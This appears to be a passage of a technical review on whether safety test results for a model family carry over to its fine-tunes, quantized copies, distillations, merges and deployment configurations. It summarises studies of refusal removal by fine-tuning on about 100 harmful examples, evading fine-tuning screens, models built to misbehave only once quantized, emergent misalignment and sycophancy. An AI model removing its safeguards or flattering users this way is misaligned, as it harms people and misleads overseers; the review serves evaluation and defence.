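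Two of the datasets train a model to reply with a single letter or a yes or no, and some models trained on them replied to harmful requests in the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The harmful rate of Qwen-8B appeared to rise from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but much of that increase occurred because the model could no longer hold a conversation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the coherence of answers as well as their safety.

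SafeTune checks each model's fluency on a fixed text, which would not reveal that a model had started answering harmful requests with nonsense. Something similar happened in its medical case study. When Seth and colleagues asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model neither refused nor helped, but repeated a stock sentence about regulations. The published averages don't rule out that such answers make up some of the 64.5-point fall for the smaller Llama on code.

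The two graders also disagreed about coherent answers. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmful rates, because a model can respond to a harmful request without giving anything dangerous. For Llama-1B trained on Alpaca, the harmful rate fell between the first and fifth epochs while the compliance rate rose overall. This weakens one conclusion from Fraser and colleagues, who used the compliance grader and found that longer training never made a model safer. With the harmfulness grader, their Llama might have seemed to become safer again. Their toxicity data gives some support to this. As their fine-tuned Llama complied with more requests for hate speech, the average toxicity of its answers hardly changed, although the toxicity of Mistral's answers did increase.

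The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion too. After training on maths, Llama-8B was safer than its parent on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. Results also differ widely between the SafeTune benchmarks. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of requests on HarmBench but only 22.1% on AdvBench. AdvBench's grader checks for stock phrases that open a refusal, so it counts a refusal worded differently as compliance.

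The SafeTune result for Dolly holds up best against these objections. All four SafeTune models lost 26 to 44 points after training on Dolly, and Fraser and colleagues found that the same data had a large effect on two other models. There is good evidence that this kind of training makes small models refuse less. It is less certain how much more harm the models would do as a result, and the small changes for maths could be increases or decreases.

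### Where little drift appeared

Taraghi and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their 235 conversational fine-tunes lost an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point safety scale, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 tended to leave safety unchanged or improve it slightly, while prompt-tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce it. Of the four parent models, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average, and Mistral's results varied the most.

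Several things could explain the difference from SafeTune's 23.5 points. Taraghi and colleagues counted harmful answers instead of missing refusals, used a smaller LoRA rank, and removed 19 models that had become much worse at conversation. Their training data may also have been less harmful. Much of it consists of polished answers from other chat models, which probably resemble what the parent models would have produced. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does little damage.

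Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found little change in most of their models when they picked the most accurate checkpoint for each task. Llama-8B's harmful rate stayed within 3 points of its parent's 5.1% on all four tasks with checkable answers. Qwen-4B became much safer on three of them. On maths, for example, its harmful rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The team saw most of the damage in the first two epochs and some recovery afterwards, whereas Zhang, Ma and colleagues saw the damage grow steadily through 20 epochs. SafeTune stops after one epoch, so it may have measured its models near their worst if the first pattern holds, or before most of the damage if the second does.

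Public fine-tunes show a similar mixture. On Han and Takahashi's safety axis, eight models scored an average of 4.9 points lower than the official Llama-3.2-1B. The average gap is 3.1 points if we exclude one of the eight, the original Llama before any instruction training. Four Qwen fine-tunes showed no average loss, but they ranged from 13 points less safe than their parent to 18 points safer. An average near zero is therefore little evidence of whether an individual variant is safe.

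### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The experiments above test how a model responds to harmful requests, but fine-tuning can also change how it responds to ordinary ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to produce insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on many unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with narrow datasets about medicine, finance and extreme sports. A test that only counts refusals could miss this effect, because the questions that reveal it may not be ones a model should refuse.

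How often this happens is unclear. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The cases were concentrated in the DeepSeek and Qwen families above 200 billion parameters, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models. In most cases, the model learned the intended task before it became misaligned, so stopping training early prevented the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of task performance.

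By contrast, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, and cites cases produced by a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible. The disagreement may arise partly because the sources define a case differently. An effect that appears under only some random seeds would not count as consistent, but it could still appear in a published fine-tune, which comes from a single run.

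Fine-tuning data can affect a model in ways unrelated to the data's meaning. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it sensitive to minor features of the training examples. A difference in answer length accounted for most of the apparent, almost immediate recovery of a misaligned model trained on a handful of good examples. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then reverse the misalignment.

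*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when different graders or thresholds score the same answers, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark compares each fine-tune with the parent on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and with a control model trained on a harmless version of the same data. An evaluator of Larch could use this design for a few fine-tunes. If the control model deteriorates as much as the fine-tune, the harmful content of the data probably did not cause the deterioration.

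A safety test that finds no misalignment after fine-tuning may still have missed some. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varied across test questions, so a short list of questions could easily miss it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three countermeasures that developers use. They reduced misalignment, but the remaining misalignment appeared only in particular contexts, including some harmless prompts. The paper also notes that stopping training early removed the effect in one model but only suppressed it in another.

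### Deliberate removal of refusals

Accidental drift usually leaves some of the parent's refusals in place, but deliberate fine-tuning can remove nearly all of them with few resources. Fraser and colleagues review several demonstrations. Lermen and Rogers-Smith cut refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1% in Llama 2 and Mixtral models, Yang and colleagues needed only 100 malicious examples, and Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections with 340 examples.

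Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared fine-tuning meant to undo a model's safety training with harmless fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each.

| Training data | Before | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Database code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| School maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |

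Mistral started at 23.6% and Qwen at 12.1%, and both also reached 100% on the harmful examples. The parents' different starting points did not affect where the models ended up. After refusals are successfully removed, the parent's refusal rate is therefore uninformative about the derived model, and no family average or prediction interval based on accidental drift applies to it. The parent's capability is still informative, since Yang and colleagues' models kept their other abilities. For these variants, the evaluator should rely on a capability test of the parent with its refusals already trained away.

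It can be hard to tell which variants belong in this group, and a variant's name is weak evidence. Han and Takahashi tested a Llama copy labelled "Abliterated", a common term for a model edited to remove its refusals, and it scored only 1.9 points below the official model on their safety axis. A fine-tune called Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose name suggests protection, scored 14.2 points below.

The fine-tuning data may not show whether a safety result still holds either. Bowen and colleagues found that a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset was enough to weaken a model's safety. If a commercial fine-tuning service screens for harmful examples, someone who wants to weaken a model can upload harmless ones instead. An evaluator who doesn't know what a Larch fine-tune was trained on should assume that its refusals are gone until a test shows otherwise.

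## Does a safety result survive compression, distillation and merging?

Larch's 200 variants include 60 quantized copies, eight distilled models and ten merges. People usually quantize a model to save memory, not to change how it handles harmful requests. Safety results should be easiest to extrapolate to quantized copies, because quantization often involves no new training and the copies' answers look much like the original's. Distilled and merged models are harder, because either may inherit behaviour from a model the evaluator has never tested.

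### What rounding does to the weights

A simple 4-bit method divides the weights into small groups and stores each weight as one of 16 evenly spaced values between the group's lowest and highest. Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The 16 values are then 0.05 apart, and three of the weights change like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
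| Stored weight | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The model multiplies each weight by an incoming signal and adds up the results. If all three signals are 1, rounding changes the total from 0.27 to 0.25, which hardly matters. If the third signal is −1 instead, the total changes sign, from 0.01 to −0.05. Rounding can therefore reverse a close decision while leaving a clear one unchanged. With 8 bits there are 256 values about 0.003 apart, and rounding these three weights could move the total by at most 0.0044, too little to change its sign.

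Three kinds of quantized copy are common. GGUF is a file format for running models on personal computers, with quantization levels from Q8_0 (about 8.5 bits per weight) down to Q2_K. AWQ and GPTQ typically use about 4 bits per weight and choose the rounded values using sample text, called calibration data.

A quality score can stay about the same while refusals disappear, partly because quality tests contain few harmful requests. If 10 of 1,000 test prompts are harmful and the copy refuses three of them instead of ten, the average score falls by at most 0.7 points. A model may also choose refusals by a narrower margin than most answers. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites evidence that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so one changed word near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

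Quantization errors are also uneven across inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tended to make large errors on the same texts, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average correlation between pairs of methods was 0.82. The study did not concern safety, but it shows that a small average error can hide large errors on particular inputs.

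### Ten copies that a quality check could approve

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a good quality score can replace a safety test. The study covered six models from four families, none larger than about 7 billion parameters. It compared 51 combinations of model and format: six baselines, 34 GGUF copies, five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. Each combination was tested on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts covered refusals, truthfulness, social bias and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

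Kadadekar calls a row *hidden-danger* if its quality falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. A *near-hidden-danger* row may lose up to 5 points of quality. Nine rows were hidden-danger and one was near-hidden-danger. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. The quality column below shows BERTScore, which measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference answer.

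| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
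| Mistral-7B (near) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The AWQ and GPTQ copies of the smallest Qwen model lost quality and safety together, so a quality check would have caught them. Across the 16 copies in the milder GGUF formats (Q8_0, Q6_K and Q5_K_M), the refusal rate changed by at most 2.73 points, as judged by a grading model, and Kadadekar rejected none of them. The six Q4_K_M copies stayed within the same limit on refusals, but one failed the wider safety checks. Three of the six Q2_K copies failed.

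Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model. All 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure gave positive correlations in some models and negative ones in others. For example, higher BERTScore went with more refusals in three models and fewer in the other three. The mixed signs are a good reason not to rely on quality scores, but they don't show that the relationship truly reverses between models. Each correlation uses at most nine rows, and if quality and safety were unrelated, any given pairing would still show mixed signs across six models 97% of the time. Kadadekar acknowledges that the ten rows in the table are stronger evidence.

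Some of those rows are less certain than others. Three are within 2.3 points of the 10-point cutoff. The published changes are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests a test of 220 prompts, few enough that chance alone could move a refusal rate by several points. The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar counted them both by matching phrases and with a grading model, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one Mistral copy. By the grading model's count, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points instead of 68, and no Q3_K_S copy changed by more than 8.18 points, which would put the Llama Q3_K_S row below the cutoff. A second grading model relabelled 11,470 answers, agreed with the first on 89.9% and left all ten classifications unchanged. But no human checked the labels, and two language models can make the same mistakes.

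The 8-point gains in quality are also surprising, since rounding discards information. The AWQ and GPTQ copies ran in different software from the GGUF ones. If the baseline ran in the GGUF software, differences in prompt formatting could explain part of the change in both quality and refusals. Kadadekar is a single independent researcher, so a repeat by another team would be valuable. The tests also covered only single requests in English.

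Testing refusals directly takes little compute at this scale. Generating all the safety test answers took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 40 minutes per row. The evaluator of Larch could run the same prompts on all 60 quantized copies in about two days if the models were equally small. This would not replace a full evaluation, but the evaluator would not have to infer refusal rates from quality scores.

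### A screen based on how refusals begin

Models often refuse in stock phrases. In the rows where refusals fell, Kadadekar noticed that the remaining refusals became longer and began in more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index turns this observation into a screen with four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, divided by the number of refusals
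- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- the average length of a refusal.

For each copy, the index measures how far each feature has moved from the baseline in either direction. It rescales these changes so that the smallest in the study is 0 and the largest is 1, then adds them up, weighting each feature in proportion to the strength of its correlation with the loss of refusals. That strength was 0.78 for the number of different openings, 0.66 for length and 0.56 for the most common opening. A score below 0.10 means low risk and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. Its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average, and the share with the most common opening had fallen by 33.5 percentage points.

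The index put 23 of the 45 quantized copies in the low-risk group and flagged the other 22, including all ten dangerous ones, for direct testing. The number of different openings alone would have caught nine of the ten with an equally large low-risk group. The three extra features therefore caught one more dangerous copy, the near-hidden-danger copy of Mistral.

To check the index, Kadadekar left out each row in turn, recalculated the weights from the other 44 and scored the missing row, with the same results. But the features and cutoffs came from the same 45 rows, and when one copy of a model was left out, its other copies stayed in. Leaving out whole models would have been a harder test. The index caught all ten dangerous rows, but with so few, its true detection rate could be as low as 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index before using it with other software or larger models.

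The screen saves less work than it may seem to, because the evaluator has to collect refusals from every copy to calculate the index, and could then just count them. A screen that needed no harmful prompts would be more useful, but Kadadekar looked for one in the models' internals without success. For instance, the direction associated with refusal had barely moved in any of the AWQ and GPTQ copies, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

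### Studies that found smaller changes

Other studies of 4-bit copies have mostly found smaller changes. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and their quantized copies 1,067 difficult questions. QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the best method for Llama, keeping it at 93% safe answers, but the worst for Mistral, reducing it from 84.8% to 76.4%. Five linguists rated some of the Llama answers and agreed that the QUIK copy was as safe as the original.

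*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two 4-bit compression methods on Qwen3-4B. The model complied with 14.7% of harmful requests at full precision, 11.0% after AWQ and 19.0% after a simpler method called INT4. With 300 prompts per test, both changes could be due to chance. Deceptive answers rose from 42.7% to 53.7% under INT4, which is less likely to be chance. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance appeared to rise from 56.7% to 77.6% under INT4, but 42% of the answers were repetitive nonsense. A grader can score nonsense as compliance, as happened with some of the fine-tuned models.

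*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports small safety losses for Llama-3.1-8B and tiny gains for Gemma-7B on English jailbreak prompts. Kaya cites *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) as further evidence that 4-bit copies may change little or even refuse more. By contrast, *Q-resafe* (2025) finds higher risk after quantization. It tested its AWQ copies under an attack on how the model picks its words, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for ordinary prompts. It also found that the content of any extra data used in quantization strongly affects safety, much as it does in fine-tuning.

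The table compares the results for AWQ. A negative figure means fewer refusals or fewer safe answers than at full precision, in percentage points.

| Model | Study | Change after AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Kadadekar | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Kadadekar | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Kaya | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kharinaev and colleagues | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* | −2.6 |
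| Mistral-7B | Kadadekar | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Kharinaev and colleagues | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Kaya | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Agnihotri and colleagues | +3.7 |
| Gemma-7B | *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* | +0.7 |

The large losses all come from Kadadekar. The studies used different prompts, graders and software, so the table can't show which of these explains the gap. But for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, AWQ gave a large loss in one study and almost none in another, so the label "AWQ" is a poor predictor of how a particular file behaves.

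Larger models can also lose refusals when compressed. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They rounded the key-value cache, the model's working memory of the conversation so far, but did not change the weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of text prediction worsened by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied widely between families, so no setting was safe for all of them. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* reports a similar pattern in ten models after other approximations of their internal signals.

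### Why two 4-bit copies can differ

Kaya's experiment helps explain the disagreement. It compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. For Qwen2.5-3B, 101 answers changed label after quantization. Of these, 68 became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful, a net rise of 35 harmful answers, or 6.2 percentage points. Kaya's hand labels gave a larger but much less certain rise of 19.4 percentage points.

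In the other test, which used 400 jailbreak prompts with no supplied opening, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance moved the opposite way, falling from 45.0% to 34.8%. The copy also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, so the fall did not reflect better judgement. Qwen3-4B showed no clear change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. The 4-bit copy's weights equal the original weights plus a rounding error. Kaya built versions with that error shuffled, replaced by random noise of equal size, or subtracted instead of added. The shuffled and random versions moved behaviour in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Subtracting the error pushed each model's behaviour the other way, though neither result was conclusive by itself. Scaling the real error from −1 to 2 times its size changed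 behaviour almost in proportion. The effect therefore depended on the exact pattern of the error, and its size alone would not have predicted the direction.

This makes it risky to extrapolate from one quantized copy to another. In the earlier rounding example, suppose a light fine-tune moves the first weight from 0.12 to 0.126. The weight then rounds up to 0.15 instead of down to 0.10, and its error changes from −0.02 to +0.024. A fine-tuned Larch can therefore have quite different rounding errors from its parent even if their weights differ only slightly. A test of the parent's 4-bit copy may not predict how quantization affects the fine-tune.

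The case for extrapolating to the 8-bit copies is stronger. In Kaya's first test, they reworded most replies and changed the label on 3% to 10% of them, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. No 8-bit copy's overall rate clearly differed from its original's, which agrees with Kadadekar's results for Q8_0. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M didn't clearly change either model Kaya tried it on. But Kaya found no measurement that predicts which 4-bit copies will change, and recommends comparing each with its original on the same prompts.

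All this assumes that nobody has tampered with the weights. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. When an unknown outsider publishes a model, even a thorough test of the full-precision version can't rule out such tampering.

### What a distilled model inherits

A distilled model, or student, usually starts from a base model's weights and trains on examples from a teacher model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studied four such models, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama bases on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model. If the samples are mostly worked maths and code, the student learns little from them about how the teacher declines a harmful request. The student also doesn't inherit the teacher's system prompt or filter, and it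 may be less capable than the teacher because it is often much smaller.

The base models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests largely survived distillation. For each base model, Tsatsos trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of request apart. Both groups of training prompts used the same alarming words, as in questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to the distilled model. The chance that a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 0.88 to 0.93 in the base models and changed by no more than 0.011 after distillation.

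The probes kept working even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. Under simple assumptions, the fraction of separating power a probe keeps should equal the cosine of the angle, which is 87% at 30 degrees. These probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because much of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Directions unrelated to safety had rotated by similar amounts, so the size of a rotation is a poor warning sign.

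The finding is useful to evaluators mainly for monitoring. One probe might work on several variants that share a base, although earlier work that Tsatsos cites found that similar detectors did not transfer between different bases. The probes also made many mistakes on new material, and in the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous. Tsatsos didn't measure the models' answers. A model can recognize a request as harmful and still comply, as fine-tuned models seem to do, so a working probe is not evidence that refusals survived.

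A student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. A short calculation shows why this is possible when the two share a parent. Let the parent's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is a small change, such as one that removed refusals. The student starts at θ and learns to copy the teacher's output on some input x. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, the two outputs differ by about Jδ. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, up to a constant factor. The overlap between this step and δ is

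δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. Even if x is a list of random numbers, the step can't point away from the change that made the teacher unsafe. The calculation covers a single small step and doesn't show how strongly any particular trait will appear. It also gives no such guarantee for a student that starts from other weights. But if someone distils an unsafe Larch fine-tune into another copy of Larch, removing every harmful example from the training data may not be enough to make the student safe.

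### What a merged model inherits

Suppose a merge averages two parent models, one that complies with 2% of harmful requests and another, without refusals, that complies with 90%. If behaviour changed in proportion to each parent's share of the mix, an equal merge would comply with 46%. To keep the merged model under the evaluator's 10% threshold, the unsafe parent could make up no more than about 9% of the mix.

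Kaya's scaled errors are a small controlled test of that proportionality, although Kaya designed them for another purpose. The original model is W and its 4-bit copy is W + E, so the version with half the error is exactly the average of the two. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 10.3 points lower for the 4-bit copy than for the original, and 5.8 points lower for the average, which is about halfway between them. But the original and its copy differ only by rounding error, while most merges combine models with different training.

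When parents differ more, the child may behave like neither of them. Suppose a toy network has two layers with one weight each, a and b. Its output is a × b, and it refuses if the output is above 0.5. A parent with a = b = 1 and a parent with a = b = −1 both have an output of 1, so both refuse. Their average has a = b = 0 and an output of 0, so it complies. Merging two fine-tunes of the same model is probably less likely to cause this than merging two models trained separately, but the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

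An evaluator therefore can't assume that a merged model is safe because both parents passed testing, or unsafe because one failed. Larch has only ten merges, so the evaluator can run the refusal test on each one.

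## Do prompts, tools, settings and hosting change the result?

The last 30 variants of Larch have the same weights as other variants on the list but run with a different prompt, toolset or settings. The same weights can score very differently on a safety test depending on how someone runs them, so results from the tested models may not apply to these variants.

### Counting the configurations

Suppose anyone who runs a Larch model can choose among three system prompts, two toolsets, two temperatures and three hosting companies, and can turn step-by-step reasoning on or off. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations of one set of weights. Larch has 170 distinct sets of weights, so the family would have 12,240 variants. For a single set of weights, pairwise sampling could cover every pair of these options in nine tests, but it could miss a problem that appears only when three options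 are combined.

A tempting shortcut is to test all 170 models in one standard configuration, and one reference model in all 72. This takes 170 + 72 − 1 = 241 tests. Let s(m, c) be the safety score of model m in configuration c, with m₀ the reference model and c₀ the standard configuration. The evaluator then predicts every other score by addition:

s(m, c) ≈ s(m, c₀) + [s(m₀, c) − s(m₀, c₀)].

The part in brackets is the effect of the configuration on the reference model. The prediction works only if the configuration has the same effect on every other model. If the effect differs between models, statisticians call this an *interaction*. Two settings can also interact, for example if a system prompt works better with one toolset than with another.

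### Safety early and late in a conversation

Most safety tests of agents (models that act through tools) open the conversation with the harmful request. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, varied what came before it. They wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account or an email inbox. Before each request, the agent completed 0 to 20 ordinary tasks with the same tools. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then judged whether the agent had acted harmfully or tried to.

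They repeated the experiment with two sentences added to the system prompt, telling the agent to prioritize safety and politely refuse harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each agent handled safely.

| Model | Default prompt, no earlier tasks | Default prompt, 20 earlier tasks | Safety prompt, no earlier tasks | Safety prompt, 20 earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
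| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 57.8% | 14.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 67.4% | 78.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.1% | 79.1% | 77.5% | 87.7% |
| Gemma-4 4B | 61.8% | 75.0% | 71.8% | 82.6% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.6% | 94.8% |

With the default prompt, all seven models were safer after 20 tasks. Much of the change came early for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 38.8% after one task and 55.1% after five.

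Testing at only one depth would have been misleading. With no earlier tasks, Qwen3.5-9B looks 9 points safer than Qwen3-4B, but after 20 tasks it is 5 points less safe. Llama-3.1-8B almost never avoids harm in a new session but is much safer after 20 tasks, so a test at either depth alone would have misjudged it. When the concern is misuse, the results with no earlier tasks matter most, because an attacker can usually start a new conversation. Sun and colleagues suggest that operators have the agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users reach it.

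To find the cause, they replaced parts of the conversation history. When they kept the ordinary requests but replaced the agent's replies with random text, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score rose from 5% to 92%. They conclude that the requests matter more than the replies. But the random replies also lowered this model's score on a test of correct tool use from 82% to 53%, so some of the gain may come from the agent no longer using its tools properly. Poor tool use doesn't explain the main result, because tool use held up when the replies were real. The effect varied with the test. On two other sets of harmful tasks, 20 ordinary tasks raised safety by an average of 23 points on one and 8 on the other.

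The effect was therefore consistent in direction but not in size. Adding Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 52 points to Gemma-4 26B's starting score would predict an impossible safety rate of 135%. It works better to assume that each model loses a similar share of its unsafe outcomes, because twenty tasks eliminated 49% to 55% of them in five of the models, and 30% and 35% in the other two.

The system prompt and the earlier tasks also interact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safety prompt alone adds 9.1 points and the 20 tasks alone add 52.1. Adding both effects gives 66.9%, but the actual figure is 87.4%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the same method gives 92.9%, but the actual figure is 78.8%. Part of the problem is that adding points ignores the 100% limit. Multiplying odds avoids this, but gives 80% for Llama, which is still too low, and 87% for Qwen, which is still too high.

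### One scaffold, opposite effects

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six large models directly and in three scaffolds, after publicly registering the hypotheses. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately, and combines the answers.

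The 2,617 test items covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. After exclusions, the experiment had 60,112 scored answers. On average, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for equivalence with direct use.

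That equivalence holds on average but not for every model. The critic raised Llama 4's overall score by 3.8 points and lowered GPT-5.2's and Mistral Large 2's by 3.9. The differences were much larger on sycophancy. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user on 500 opinion questions.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
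| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 34.2% |

Map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but it made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. An evaluator who applied the average effect to Opus would predict 49.4%, 17 points too high. With 500 questions per model, chance can't plausibly explain an error that large.

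The way each model splits the question may be part of the reason. About half of Opus's sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, compared with about a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus resisted agreeing 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned them and 46.0% when they didn't. But these mentions weren't assigned at random, so the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways.

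Map-reduce also interfered with the test, because most of the benchmarks were multiple choice and the answer options usually disappeared when the model split the question. Options were visible in 75 of 150 questions before the split but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for the parts. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Opus had answered 189 of them safely in direct use and 157 under map-reduce, and it answered 186 safely once the options were back. Llama 4 had dropped from 158 to 143 and stayed at 143 with the options restored.

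The answer format can change which model looks safer. In a separate experiment with 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 beat Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but Opus won by 75.0% to 60.0% when the models had to write their own answers. The two formats used different scoring methods, so grading may explain part of the change. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the same research, reports that government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore gave one model the same maths test in late 2024 and got different results. They traced the difference to how they extracted the answers and how long they let the model write.

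The scaffold results warrant caution because Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus, one of the models under test, and tested simple scaffolds rather than commercial products. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so Opus alone doesn't explain the loss. The sycophancy result depends more on particular models and still needs independent replication.

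### Changing only the words

Scaffolds differ in both structure and instructions. To separate their effects, Gringras used the same chain of four model calls throughout and changed only the strength of the instruction to check the answer.

On 300 questions about social bias, neutral instructions changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points compared with a direct answer. Insistent instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. The models became too cautious, saying the answer was unknown 31.6% of the time when the passage did contain it, up from 9.4%. On a test of common misconceptions, equally insistent instructions to look for misconceptions improved all six models by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

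Moderate wording had less regular effects. On the misconceptions test, GPT-5.2 scored 90.7% when asked directly, 86.3% with neutral instructions and 93.7% with the most insistent ones. Rewordings that keep the meaning, such as a change of tone, are even harder to assess, because their effects may differ between models and may be no larger than the variation between runs. An evaluator who tries them should also run the original wording many times to measure that variation.

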